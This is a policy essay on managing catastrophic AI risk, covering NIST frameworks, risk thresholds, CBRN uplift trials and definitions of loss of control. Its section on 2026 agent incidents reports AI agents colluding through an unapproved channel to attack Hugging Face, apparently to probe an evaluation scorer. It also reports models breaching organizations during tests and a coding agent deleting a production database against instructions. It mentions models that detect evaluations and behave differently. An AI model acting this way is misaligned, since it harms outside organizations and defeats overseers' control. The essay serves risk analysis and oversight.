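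The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough. Koessler and colleagues accept much of it. There are few past incidents to learn from, so the estimates depend on models and expert judgment. Companies know what their systems can do, but governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, so a regulator may have to check it by making its own. One safeguard would be to ask different experts about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the final figure.

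For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues would not base a release decision on a risk estimate alone. They suggest that regulators or companies first set the acceptable level of risk and then work out which model capabilities would push the risk above it. Companies would test mainly for those capabilities, which they can measure more reliably than risk. This approach would still depend on an uncertain risk estimate, but a regulator could make it before any company had a finished product to sell.

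Imprecise risk estimates are a good reason not to treat a threshold as an automatic rule, but a weaker reason to let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies accept some level of risk every time they release a model, whether or not they estimate it. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define the limit, and that legitimacy does not depend on precise estimates. Precision matters much more for enforcement, because a company accused of exceeding the limit could dispute the estimate.

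A limit on each developer would also leave the total risk uncapped. If ten developers each ran an independent 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a disaster, the public would face about a 1 in 1,000 chance every year. US regulators of rocket launches replaced three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and blast, with a single combined limit of 1 in 10,000.

Shavell also notes that safety regulation does not make a company that obeys the rules pay for the risk that remains. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a developer that met an annual limit of 1 in a million on the chance of causing one would still impose an expected cost of $1 million a year on everyone else. Because developers do not pay this cost, more of them may enter the business than if they did.

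## Managing risks that have no history of incidents

A limit on the chance of a disaster is useful only to someone who can estimate that chance, and people estimate most risks by counting past accidents. Car insurers, for example, can price policies because millions of drivers have crashed. AI developers have a similar incident history for biased decisions, leaked data and wrong answers, but not for mass casualties, because nobody has recorded an AI catastrophe on that scale.

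A framework built on measurement favors familiar harms. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 40 percent of qualified applicants from one group and 20 percent from another. A test on 300 qualified applicants from each group would almost certainly reveal the gap, and the employer could fix the tool and test it again. Nobody can run a comparable test for the chance that a model contributes to a massacre. Under MANAGE 1.2, NIST tells organizations to prioritize risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". A danger of unknown likelihood, with no established method for reducing it, can rank low on two of those three criteria however severe it is.

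### Why NIST left speculative risks out

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), which covers systems that produce text, images and other content, is limited to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and leaves out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. NIST's reasons are that some risks are unknown, so nobody can define their scope, and others are known but hard to estimate because so many people use the systems in so many ways. The agency also cites outsiders' limited knowledge of the training data and the immature science of measuring AI.

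A risk can meet this rule without having harmed anyone. NIST accepted experiments as evidence for CBRN misuse and included it among its twelve risks, even though the studies it cited had found that language models gave attack planners minimal help beyond a search engine. The list omits loss of control. It also omits harm to workers, a more immediate concern. In Miller's *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence* (2024), Jessica Newman, who directed an AI security program at UC Berkeley, complained that NIST had ignored requests from numerous groups to add harm to workers.

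NIST planned to add risks in later editions as evidence emerged, but it said AI incidents had no formal reporting channels. Public databases decided case by case what to record, and some based the decision on the amount of media coverage. The evidence for a later edition would therefore depend partly on which incidents journalists covered. NIST's definition of an incident also requires that an AI system contribute to actual harm, so a dangerous act stopped in time would not count.

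### What a clean record proves

Suppose companies have deployed 300 powerful AI systems and none has caused a catastrophe. If each deployment had the same independent 1 percent chance of causing one, the chance of a clean record would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only rates above about 1 percent per deployment. The general version, which statisticians call the rule of three, puts this upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without an event.

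| True chance of catastrophe per deployment | Chance of a clean record after 300 deployments | Clean deployments needed to exclude that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.97% | 3 million |

If each deployment had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a clean record would be almost as likely as if the risk were zero. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before seeing the record would favor zero by about 51 to 49 afterward. Yet if companies made 1,000 such deployments a year, a 1 in 10,000 risk would mean roughly a 10 percent chance of catastrophe every year.

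Counting conversations instead of deployments makes the record look stronger than it is. After a billion conversations without a catastrophe, an analyst could rule out any rate above 3 in a billion. But that rate would still produce three catastrophes on average over the next billion conversations. Whatever the unit, a clean record cannot rule out an average of up to about three events over an equal amount of future use.

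The calculation also assumes that future deployments will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when each generation of models can do things the last one could not. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986. They write that the successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. At 95 percent confidence, nine flights without a loss rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent.

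A clean record is still evidence against very high estimates of risk. For example, 300 deployments without an incident would all but rule out a risk of 5 percent per deployment. But they could not settle whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or zero, which is much closer to what policymakers disagree about.

### The dispute over evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities advance quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

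Casper and colleagues worry more about waiting for evidence. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that the available evidence is skewed. Companies disclose selectively; Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, and many of them work for or receive funding from companies that would face regulation. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore systematically neglect certain problems.

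They also compare today's calls for more evidence with earlier ones from the tobacco and fossil fuel debates. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows how an industry can abuse a demand for proof, but the cases differ. The US Surgeon General had already concluded by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing existing evidence, whereas much of the evidence on catastrophic AI risk does not exist yet.

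Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known skeptics. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), as quoted by Casper and colleagues, calls it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI, because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to spread through the economy. On this view, institutions will have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, meaning measures that limit damage from many kinds of failure, over drastic restrictions aimed at one speculative disaster. For example, better cyber defenses are worth having even if no AI system ever escapes control.

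The point about calibration is sound, but it applies equally to low estimates, because someone who says the risk is negligible has no more past data than someone who says it is 10 percent. The case for resilience does not depend on either estimate, but it does assume that a society can absorb the damage and recover.

Other critics object to the priority given to extreme risks. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter ignored the harms of systems already in use, including the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. Raman and colleagues criticized risk thresholds on similar grounds. The concern is partly practical, since a company with five people working on AI risk cannot give every danger equal attention.

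A standard of evidence strict enough to screen out speculative disasters can also screen out the present harms that some critics put first. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford center on geopolitics and technology, who dismissed action on AI discrimination because there hadn't been "massive evidence" of such discrimination. They also note that developers can easily train a model not to make openly racist statements, while subtler bias in its word associations persists and is harder to detect.

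How strict the standard is should also depend on what a government wants to do. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued in 2024 that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". (Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen had industry ties that the article did not disclose.) NIST's profile is voluntary, so if it had included loss of control and the danger had proved imaginary, the result would have been some wasted staff time. A better reason for leaving out loss of control is that NIST might not have known what to tell organizations to measure.

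### Rules that produce evidence

Governments can require companies to produce the missing information, a middle course between acting now and waiting. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. The researchers accept that scientific uncertainty may be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

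Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for AI regulation, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. Companies would have to document their risks and give authorities access to the records, with redacted versions for the public. Without such requirements, the researchers argue, companies have a reason to put as little as possible in writing. They cite legal advice that warns engineers against describing dangers in emails that an opposing lawyer might obtain. In February 2025 they judged that the EU fully met nine of the goals and the United States only one, the existence of a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since added some reporting duties at state level.

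The skeptics accept much of this. Bommasani's group called for incident reporting and monitoring, and Narayanan and Kapoor also treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal. The two sides still disagree over what governments should do before there is evidence, and over how much paperwork is acceptable. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of registering models practically negligible, but they do not measure it.

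Someone must also be able to act on the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that in places that host no frontier developer, governments had set up almost every evaluation body without power to act on its findings. Even a perfect reporting system cannot produce a frequency for catastrophes that have not happened, so it can only supply material for indirect estimates.

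### Substitutes for an incident history

Capability evaluations test what a model can do before anyone uses it to cause harm. A model that cannot complete any step of a cyberattack is unlikely to carry out the whole attack, so failure is reassuring if the tests were thorough. But 300 runs without a dangerous act rule out only rates above about 1 percent per run, at 95 percent confidence. A popular product may run millions of times a day, so even a much lower rate could produce many dangerous acts.

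Laboratory results may also not carry over to ordinary use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, notes that models can give different outputs for the same input and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated. A model that detects a test might behave well during it and differently afterward. A capability test also does not measure how many people would misuse the capability.

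**Precursor events** are smaller failures that could lead to a large one. US nuclear regulators study unusual events at reactors and estimate how likely each was to lead to core damage, so they can learn about meltdowns even from years without one. The method multiplies the number of precursors by the chance that each one leads to disaster. Suppose 80 serious AI incidents occur in a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 8 percent. At 1 in a million, it would be less than 1 in 10,000. Nuclear engineers can estimate that chance because they know how reactors fail and which backup systems remain, but nobody has a comparable model for AI.

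**Causal pathway models** map how an AI disaster could unfold. Chin starts with a hazard, such as a model with biological expertise, and traces the steps to an event, such as the release of a pathogen, and then to mass injury. Chin deliberately leaves out probabilities. A developer can use the flowchart to see where a safeguard could break the chain without knowing how likely the chain is. The method's weakness is that analysts can map only the routes they think of. Chin also cites Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small faults in a complicated system combine in unforeseen ways even when each part seems to work as intended. A single chain of steps represents such accidents poorly.

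**Probabilistic risk assessment** assigns a probability to each step in a possible incident. If an attack needs three steps with chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50, and each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. If all three estimates are too low by a factor of three, the true figure is about 1 in 370. Analysts can still use the assessment to see which step matters most and where experts disagree.

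Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a statistical model that would keep updating such an estimate while an AI system operates. They define risk as expected harm, but acknowledge that their model doesn't observe the size of the harm, its probability or the risk itself. The model compares the system's behavior with its predictions and uses the difference to infer hidden risk levels for the system's data, hardware and model. This could help with a system that deteriorates visibly, but would provide little warning if a system behaved normally until a single disastrous act. The paper's proofs also depend on stated assumptions that no one can check against a past catastrophe.

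**Expert elicitation** fills the gaps by asking specialists for probabilities. Splitting the steps among different experts, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, does not make the answers accurate. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a tournament in which the median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38 percent. Neither group has a track record on questions like this one, so a regulator could not use past accuracy to decide which to believe.

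A pathway that nobody imagined will be missing from the flowchart, the probability estimate and probably the capability test. Precursor events can still reveal such a pathway, because they can surprise the people studying them.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 developers and testers began to disclose events of that kind involving AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. According to Schwab and colleagues, two developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published accounts in July of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

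The largest known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agents broke into its systems from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on July 20 (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, investigated separately and reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

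Several other disclosures followed. On July 30 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an opinion article, lists other disclosures and their delays.

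| Organization running the agents | Event | Time until detection, confirmation or notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face, July 11–13 | OpenAI linked it to its agents on July 20 |
| OpenAI | Breach involving an Australian government health portal | 84 days until OpenAI notified Australia |
| Anthropic | False tip sent to Philadelphia police, July 18 | 72 days undetected |
| Google | Breach of three companies, May | About four months until Google confirmed it |

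The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Its author puts the likely total above 80, but that is a personal tally, and the author co-founded Mitiga, a security company that could benefit from concern about such incidents.

Broader databases also show a rise in reported incidents. Schwab and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and that an OECD monitor shows a sharper rise in reports since January 2025. They treat both as indicators rather than complete counts. More people used AI in 2025 and more journalists covered it, so the totals could rise even if each system became safer.

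### Whether these were near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The agent incidents harmed some outsiders, though on a scale far below any definition of catastrophe. They are therefore better described as possible precursors, though it is unclear of what.

These incidents meet only part of the definition of loss of control. People could not reliably constrain the agents, and in some cases did not notice for months, but none of the accounts above describes an agent that its developer had found and could not stop. The long delays are still some of the most troubling evidence in the record, because a developer that discovers a breach after 72 days can end it only if the agent has done nothing in the meantime to prevent that.

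The causes also differ. According to the TechRadar article, Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. An agent that attacks a target it was told is simulated is closer to following instructions than to defying them, and the remedy is to correct the network setting. The Hugging Face case is harder to explain that way, because hundreds of agents communicated through an unapproved channel and then acted together against an outside company.

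The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, raises the concern that some AI incidents may persist even though established technical practices could prevent them. If most of the 2026 incidents were of that type, they would be stronger evidence of carelessness than of uncontrollable machines. That would be only partly reassuring, because careless companies will also run future, more capable models.

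The incidents do not yield a rate, because the public knows roughly how many events the companies disclosed but not how many test runs took place. The UK institute's figures do include the number of runs, but there were only ten, and several of the nineteen events may have had a common cause. The unit of counting is also unclear, since the Hugging Face incident could count as one break-in or as about 700 agents misbehaving. Disclosure is also biased toward breaches that outside victims noticed, because those are harder to keep quiet.

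The record does show that agents have acted outside their limits in ways that affected real organizations, and a developer working through MAP 5.1 can cite it under "public incident reports". Under its own 2024 rule, NIST could no longer exclude unauthorized action by agents as speculative, and the agency has since issued incident-response practices for such action. But the precursor method depends on the step from a breached company to a catastrophe that nobody can halt, and that step remains unmeasured.

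*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reaches a similarly limited conclusion, finding "weak plausibility" for loss of control scenarios. It advises policymakers to treat this as a baseline for monitoring, not a ceiling on the risk. A regulator could reasonably use the finding to decide how much to spend on tracking loss of control, but not to declare a new model safe.

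Better monitoring would require reports of the events that safeguards stopped as well as those they missed. If agents tried to leave their test environment 1,000 times and succeeded 30 times, the safeguards would have failed 3 percent of the time, but that rate can't be calculated from the 30 successes alone. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners lacked shared information about incidents and repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring them. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, which found that neither requires developers to report near misses, such as the 970 blocked attempts in this example, or combines related incidents that are individually too small to report.

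## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

CBRN misuse has as few past incidents as loss of control, but US guidance took it up more readily than any other extreme risk. One reason is that a person is responsible for the misuse. Someone who uses a model to build a chemical weapon breaks laws and treaties that predate modern AI, and officials can plan for that person without first deciding whether software could act against its makers. China's framework also warns that AI could spread knowledge of such weapons.

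Agencies already track weapons threats, and methods for judging dangerous research already exist. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, the NIST unit that tests frontier models, notes in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) that developers can draw on existing reviews of life-science research that could be used for good or harm. Laboratory work breaks down into steps with clear technical requirements, so evaluators can check where a model helps. The federal government can contribute what companies lack, such as intelligence about who might attempt an attack.

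For CBRN misuse, experiments can also help answer whether a model lets people do something they otherwise could not. Researchers call this help uplift and measure it by comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only other available tools.

### The Generative AI Profile

CBRN is the first of twelve risk categories in NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which lists them alphabetically. The others include confabulation (false output that a system presents confidently), privacy, harmful bias and environmental damage.

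NIST notes that much of the knowledge relevant to these weapons is public, but that a language model could help someone without scientific training find and understand it. That person would still need expertise, materials and facilities, so the effect depends on whether a lack of information is what currently stops attackers. NIST adds that specialized design tools trained on scientific data may help more with chemistry and biology than text-based models can.

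NIST made its description more cautious during drafting. In the April 2024 draft, it wrote that the current generation of language models could not plan a biological attack. In the final version, it wrote only that models available when the studies took place did not substantially increase the likelihood of such an attack. It also dropped an example in which testers obtained general information about unconventional weapons from OpenAI's GPT-4.

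Most of the Profile consists of 212 suggested actions, each with tags for the risks it addresses. An action can have several tags. A hand count gives these totals:

| Risk | Actions with this tag | Share of all actions | Actions with only this tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful bias and homogenization | 57 | 27% | 13 |
| CBRN | 31 | 15% | 0 |
| Data privacy | 29 | 14% | 2 |
| Confabulation | 18 | 8% | 4 |

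CBRN has slightly more tags than privacy, a large change from the AI RMF, which never mentions weapons. But only seven of the 31 tagged actions mention CBRN in their text. The rest are general measures, such as collecting views on unacceptable uses, that would also help with other problems.

NIST's seven specific actions cover several stages of a model's life. Before developing a highly capable model, an organization should plan how to test its CBRN capabilities. It should also check training data for CBRN information, remove it "where appropriate", and monitor the model after release. NIST names ready-to-use benchmarks and statistical measures for bias but no benchmark for weapons, so developers have to know already what a good test looks like.

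The Profile also weakens the AI RMF's instruction to stop work. One CBRN-tagged action is to "devise a plan to halt" development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. A plan is useful, but a company could write one and never use it. Another action broadens the examples of unacceptable risk, replacing catastrophic risks that "are present" with large-scale risks that "could occur". Almost any powerful model might meet that description.

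### What AI 800-1 adds

NIST AI 800-1, the AI Safety Institute's voluntary guidance on misuse, is mainly for the original developers of dual-use foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety. The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.

Before training a model, a developer forecasts what it will be able to do by studying similar models already in use, and records how uncertain the forecast is. The developer then writes threat profiles, each of which identifies a possible attacker, the sequence of tasks the attacker would have to complete, the tasks the model would help with, and the harm that would follow. A lone attacker with little training and an organized group with money and laboratory access need separate profiles, because the same model could remove the main obstacle for one and make little difference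 to the other.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute sorts the obstacles to chemical and biological misuse into technical, operational and motivational barriers. A model might explain a procedure but could not supply a laboratory. It could also tempt someone who would otherwise not have tried by making a difficult project look manageable.

The developer next estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat and plans safeguards in proportion. If the developer is relying on keeping the model's weights secret, it should develop the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. Before release, it measures dangerous capabilities and hires or assembles a red team, a group that tries to defeat the safeguards. The institute wants this team to know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and to have extra help if an attacker would have more time than the team does.

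These steps answer some of the questions the AI RMF left open for the chatbot developer whose volunteers planned an attack on paper. Under AI 800-1, the trial should be large enough to rule out a worrying effect, and the participants' expertise should match the attacker's in the threat profile. The developer should have a red team test a filter before relying on it. Before publishing the weights, the developer should consider how hard publication is to undo. The institute still does not say how large an effect is worrying.

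The developer still decides whether to release the model. If it can't adequately manage the risk, it should "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed". The institute suggests allowing a margin of safety between the risk estimated before release and the risk the model may pose in use, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain harms. It also says that delaying development may be appropriate if no available safeguard is enough. But it ties all these judgments to the developer's own risk tolerance, and the AI RMF has the same weakness.

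Some headings became softer between drafts. In Miller's summary of the first draft, developers were to "ensure that misuse risk is managed" before deployment and to manage the risk of model theft. In the second draft, the institute asks them to "mitigate" misuse risk and adds "if necessary" to the objective on unauthorized access. This wording allows for the many models that do not need strict protection, but it also gives developers more room to decide that their own models are among them.

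### What AI 800-1 leaves out, and whether it became final

The institute limited AI 800-1 to intentional harm. The main text excludes accidents, although the appendix on chemical and biological risk suggests that organizations may also consider harm from researchers with poor safety practices. The guidance also excludes smaller, specialized models, even though the institute acknowledges that people could misuse many of them. The biological design tools that NIST raised concerns about in the Profile can therefore fall outside its more detailed guidance.

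Radiological and nuclear weapons receive less attention than chemical and biological ones. The general steps cover them, but the second draft has appendices only for chemical and biological misuse and for cyber misuse. The institute's guidance on designing tests is in the chemical and biological appendix, so a developer worried about nuclear risk would have to adapt it.

AI 800-1 appears never to have been finalized. The institute was acting partly under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, five days after the second draft came out. Comments remained open until March 15 (NIST, 2025), and biosecurity specialists submitted some, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models Request for Comment* (2025). Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*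 (2024), updated in March 2026, still calls the document a draft and describes it as an active initiative as of August 2025. Developers can follow a draft as easily as a final text, but courts and parties to a contract are less likely to treat it as a settled standard.

### How to measure uplift

Suppose people attempting a difficult task succeed 1 percent of the time with ordinary tools and 2 percent of the time with a model. The absolute uplift is only one percentage point, but the relative uplift is a factor of two. If 200 people tried each year, the expected number of successes would rise from two to four. If the model also encouraged 200 more people to try, it would rise to eight. A trial can measure the change in success rates but not the change in the number of people trying, because the organizers recruit the participants.

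Realistic trials are expensive, and some would be dangerous, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes cheaper substitutes. Evaluators can ask the model a large set of questions, have experts judge its advice, or have participants perform a harmless task that requires similar skills. They can also compare a new model with an older, well-studied one. But the institute notes that leading models often match human experts on the simpler tests, so evaluators can seldom cite a poor result as reassurance.

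The choice of baseline can hide a growing risk. The institute tells developers to count only the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, including other AI models. This is reasonable, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is freely available. But if each new release raised an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the previous one, ten releases would multiply that chance by about 2.6, though no single release would look alarming. Comparing each model's users with a group that has no AI would reveal the total increase.

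### The evidence from 2026

The strongest direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial published in February 2026. The trial split 153 novices into a group with access to language models and a group limited to the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for part of the work of producing a virus. About 5.2 percent of the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

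The models may still have helped a little. Participants who had them did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

The main result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. With about 76 people in each group and a success rate near 7 percent without AI, a trial has a good chance of detecting an effect only if the models raise the rate to roughly 22 percent. Reliably detecting a doubling would have required about 300 people in each group. Most participants in both groups failed, which made differences harder to see.

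The models are also out of date, because developers have released several generations since mid-2025. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. The main evidence on those models is in system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

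The two findings are compatible because the trial studied beginners using older models, while Anthropic was describing capable groups using a newer model with its protections removed. Someone with training and equipment may gain more from expert advice than a beginner who cannot yet carry it out. Anthropic set its own threshold and decided whether the model had crossed it, so its judgment deserves less weight than an independent trial. Its warning about well-resourced attackers is more credible, because a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate that danger.

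NIST's claim that models provided minimal help beyond a search engine was reasonable in July 2024, but it is a poor guide to the models of 2026. A developer that skipped testing because of it would be relying on studies of much older systems.

### Coverage levels and the limits of a misuse approach

| Text | Coverage level for CBRN misuse | What limits the rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF (2023) | Not named | NIST mentions misuse but no weapons |
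| Generative AI Profile (2024) | Assessed | NIST calls for testing and a plan to halt, but no test result triggers the halt |
| AI 800-1, second draft (2025) | Controlled, on a generous reading | The developer decides when the risk is too high |

The Profile's rating is based on its calls for a test plan and checks of training data, since NIST does not supply the test. AI 800-1 reaches the highest level mainly because of one recommendation on theft. It recommends that a developer that learns of an increased risk of unauthorized access adjust or halt development until the risk is under control. The recommendation includes a trigger, an action and a condition for resuming, but does not quantify any of them.

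The approach works less well when nobody intends the harm. A threat profile needs a threat actor, and an AI agent that breaks into a company on its own initiative has no malicious user behind it. Many of the safeguards in AI 800-1 act on users, such as refusing their requests or closing their accounts. They would have done little in the Hugging Face break-in, where the developer was running the agents. Limits on moving a model's weights could stop either a thief or a model trying to copy itself, but a developer following AI 800-1 would test those limits against thieves and might never test them against its own model.

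US officials also knew of the danger that AI systems could evade human control. The 2023 executive order defined dual-use foundation models partly by their potential to do so through deception. The U.S. AI Safety Institute copied that wording into its glossary but limited the guidance to deliberate misuse. NIST's April 2024 draft of the Profile listed misaligned goals and deceptive behavior by AI systems under "Human-AI Configuration", a category about how people and AI systems interact. The final definition of that category keeps over-reliance and emotional attachment but omits misaligned goals and deception.

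## What loss of control and autonomous replication mean

Officials have to define loss of control before they can write it into a framework, and the definitions in use differ on fairly basic cases. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control events from public information, an AI policy practitioner calls the term "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, the term covers a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails.

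### Three definitions

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to "adequately constrain" an autonomous general-purpose AI system, with unintended and "potentially catastrophic" consequences. On a strict reading, the definition therefore excludes a system that has escaped all constraint but has not yet done anything. This is a problem for emergency planners, who would most want to know about the system at that point.

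The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a stricter test for the loss itself, requiring that AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), referred to "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a loss would count if recovery were possible but extremely costly. The new wording includes such cases but doesn't quantify "extremely costly". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording for catastrophic cases and bases its response framework on the difference between costly and impossible recovery, because a government can still choose a costly recovery.

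Schwab and colleagues use a broad rule because they need to find relevant provisions in the laws and guidelines of twenty jurisdictions. It covers systems that "cannot be reliably controlled, corrected, interrupted or shut down", systems that "resist or circumvent human oversight", and systems that "recursively self-improve", meaning that they improve their own design and use the better version to improve it again. A system only has to meet one of these conditions. One that evaded oversight once would count even if engineers stopped it the same afternoon, and so would a self-improving system that its developer could still switch off. This breadth helps in a search of legal texts, but a government that used the same wording to declare emergencies would declare them too often.

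Loss of control here means an inability to reliably constrain, correct or shut down a system, which is close to the first of these three conditions. This definition leaves out self-improvement, which could lead to a loss of control but is distinct from it.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares several official definitions that are even broader. The EU's code of practice refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which arguably covers a recent case in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The Safety Report's definition does not cover that case, because regaining control was simple. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators",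 which would also cover a good deal of ordinary software.

Stix and colleagues propose degrees instead of a single line. They place events on two axes, how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
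- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues put the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. An escaped model that destroyed $1.2 billion of property would fall below their line for bounded loss of control, although it could meet the catastrophic threshold in California's SB 53. The evidence behind the scale is thin. They reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate the damage, four of which ended in extinction. They say that none of the boundaries is exact.

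### Malfunction, misuse and overreliance

A malfunction can cause a loss of control, but people can recover from an ordinary malfunction by restarting, correcting or withdrawing the system. Stix and colleagues expect that some malfunctions would still occur even if researchers solved misalignment, the problem of systems whose goals conflict with what people intend. A system can also be misaligned without being out of control. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned the wrong goal, but people had no trouble stopping it.

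In misuse, a person directs the system toward harm, so somebody still controls it. Chin attributes CBRN misuse to humans and a sudden loss of control to the AI system. The two overlap if someone deliberately builds or instructs a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control. Such a case would begin as misuse and become loss of control once the person could no longer stop the system.

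People can lose control of AI through overreliance, even if no system rebels. The Safety Report calls this "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer direct the outcome. In the "active" kind, systems undermine control themselves. Chin describes gradual loss of control as the result of many systems interacting, with no single defining event. He compares this to the US stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when one large sell order set off automated trading that erased almost $1 trillion in value. Prices rebounded in less than half an hour, but traders had become dependent on the algorithms over years.

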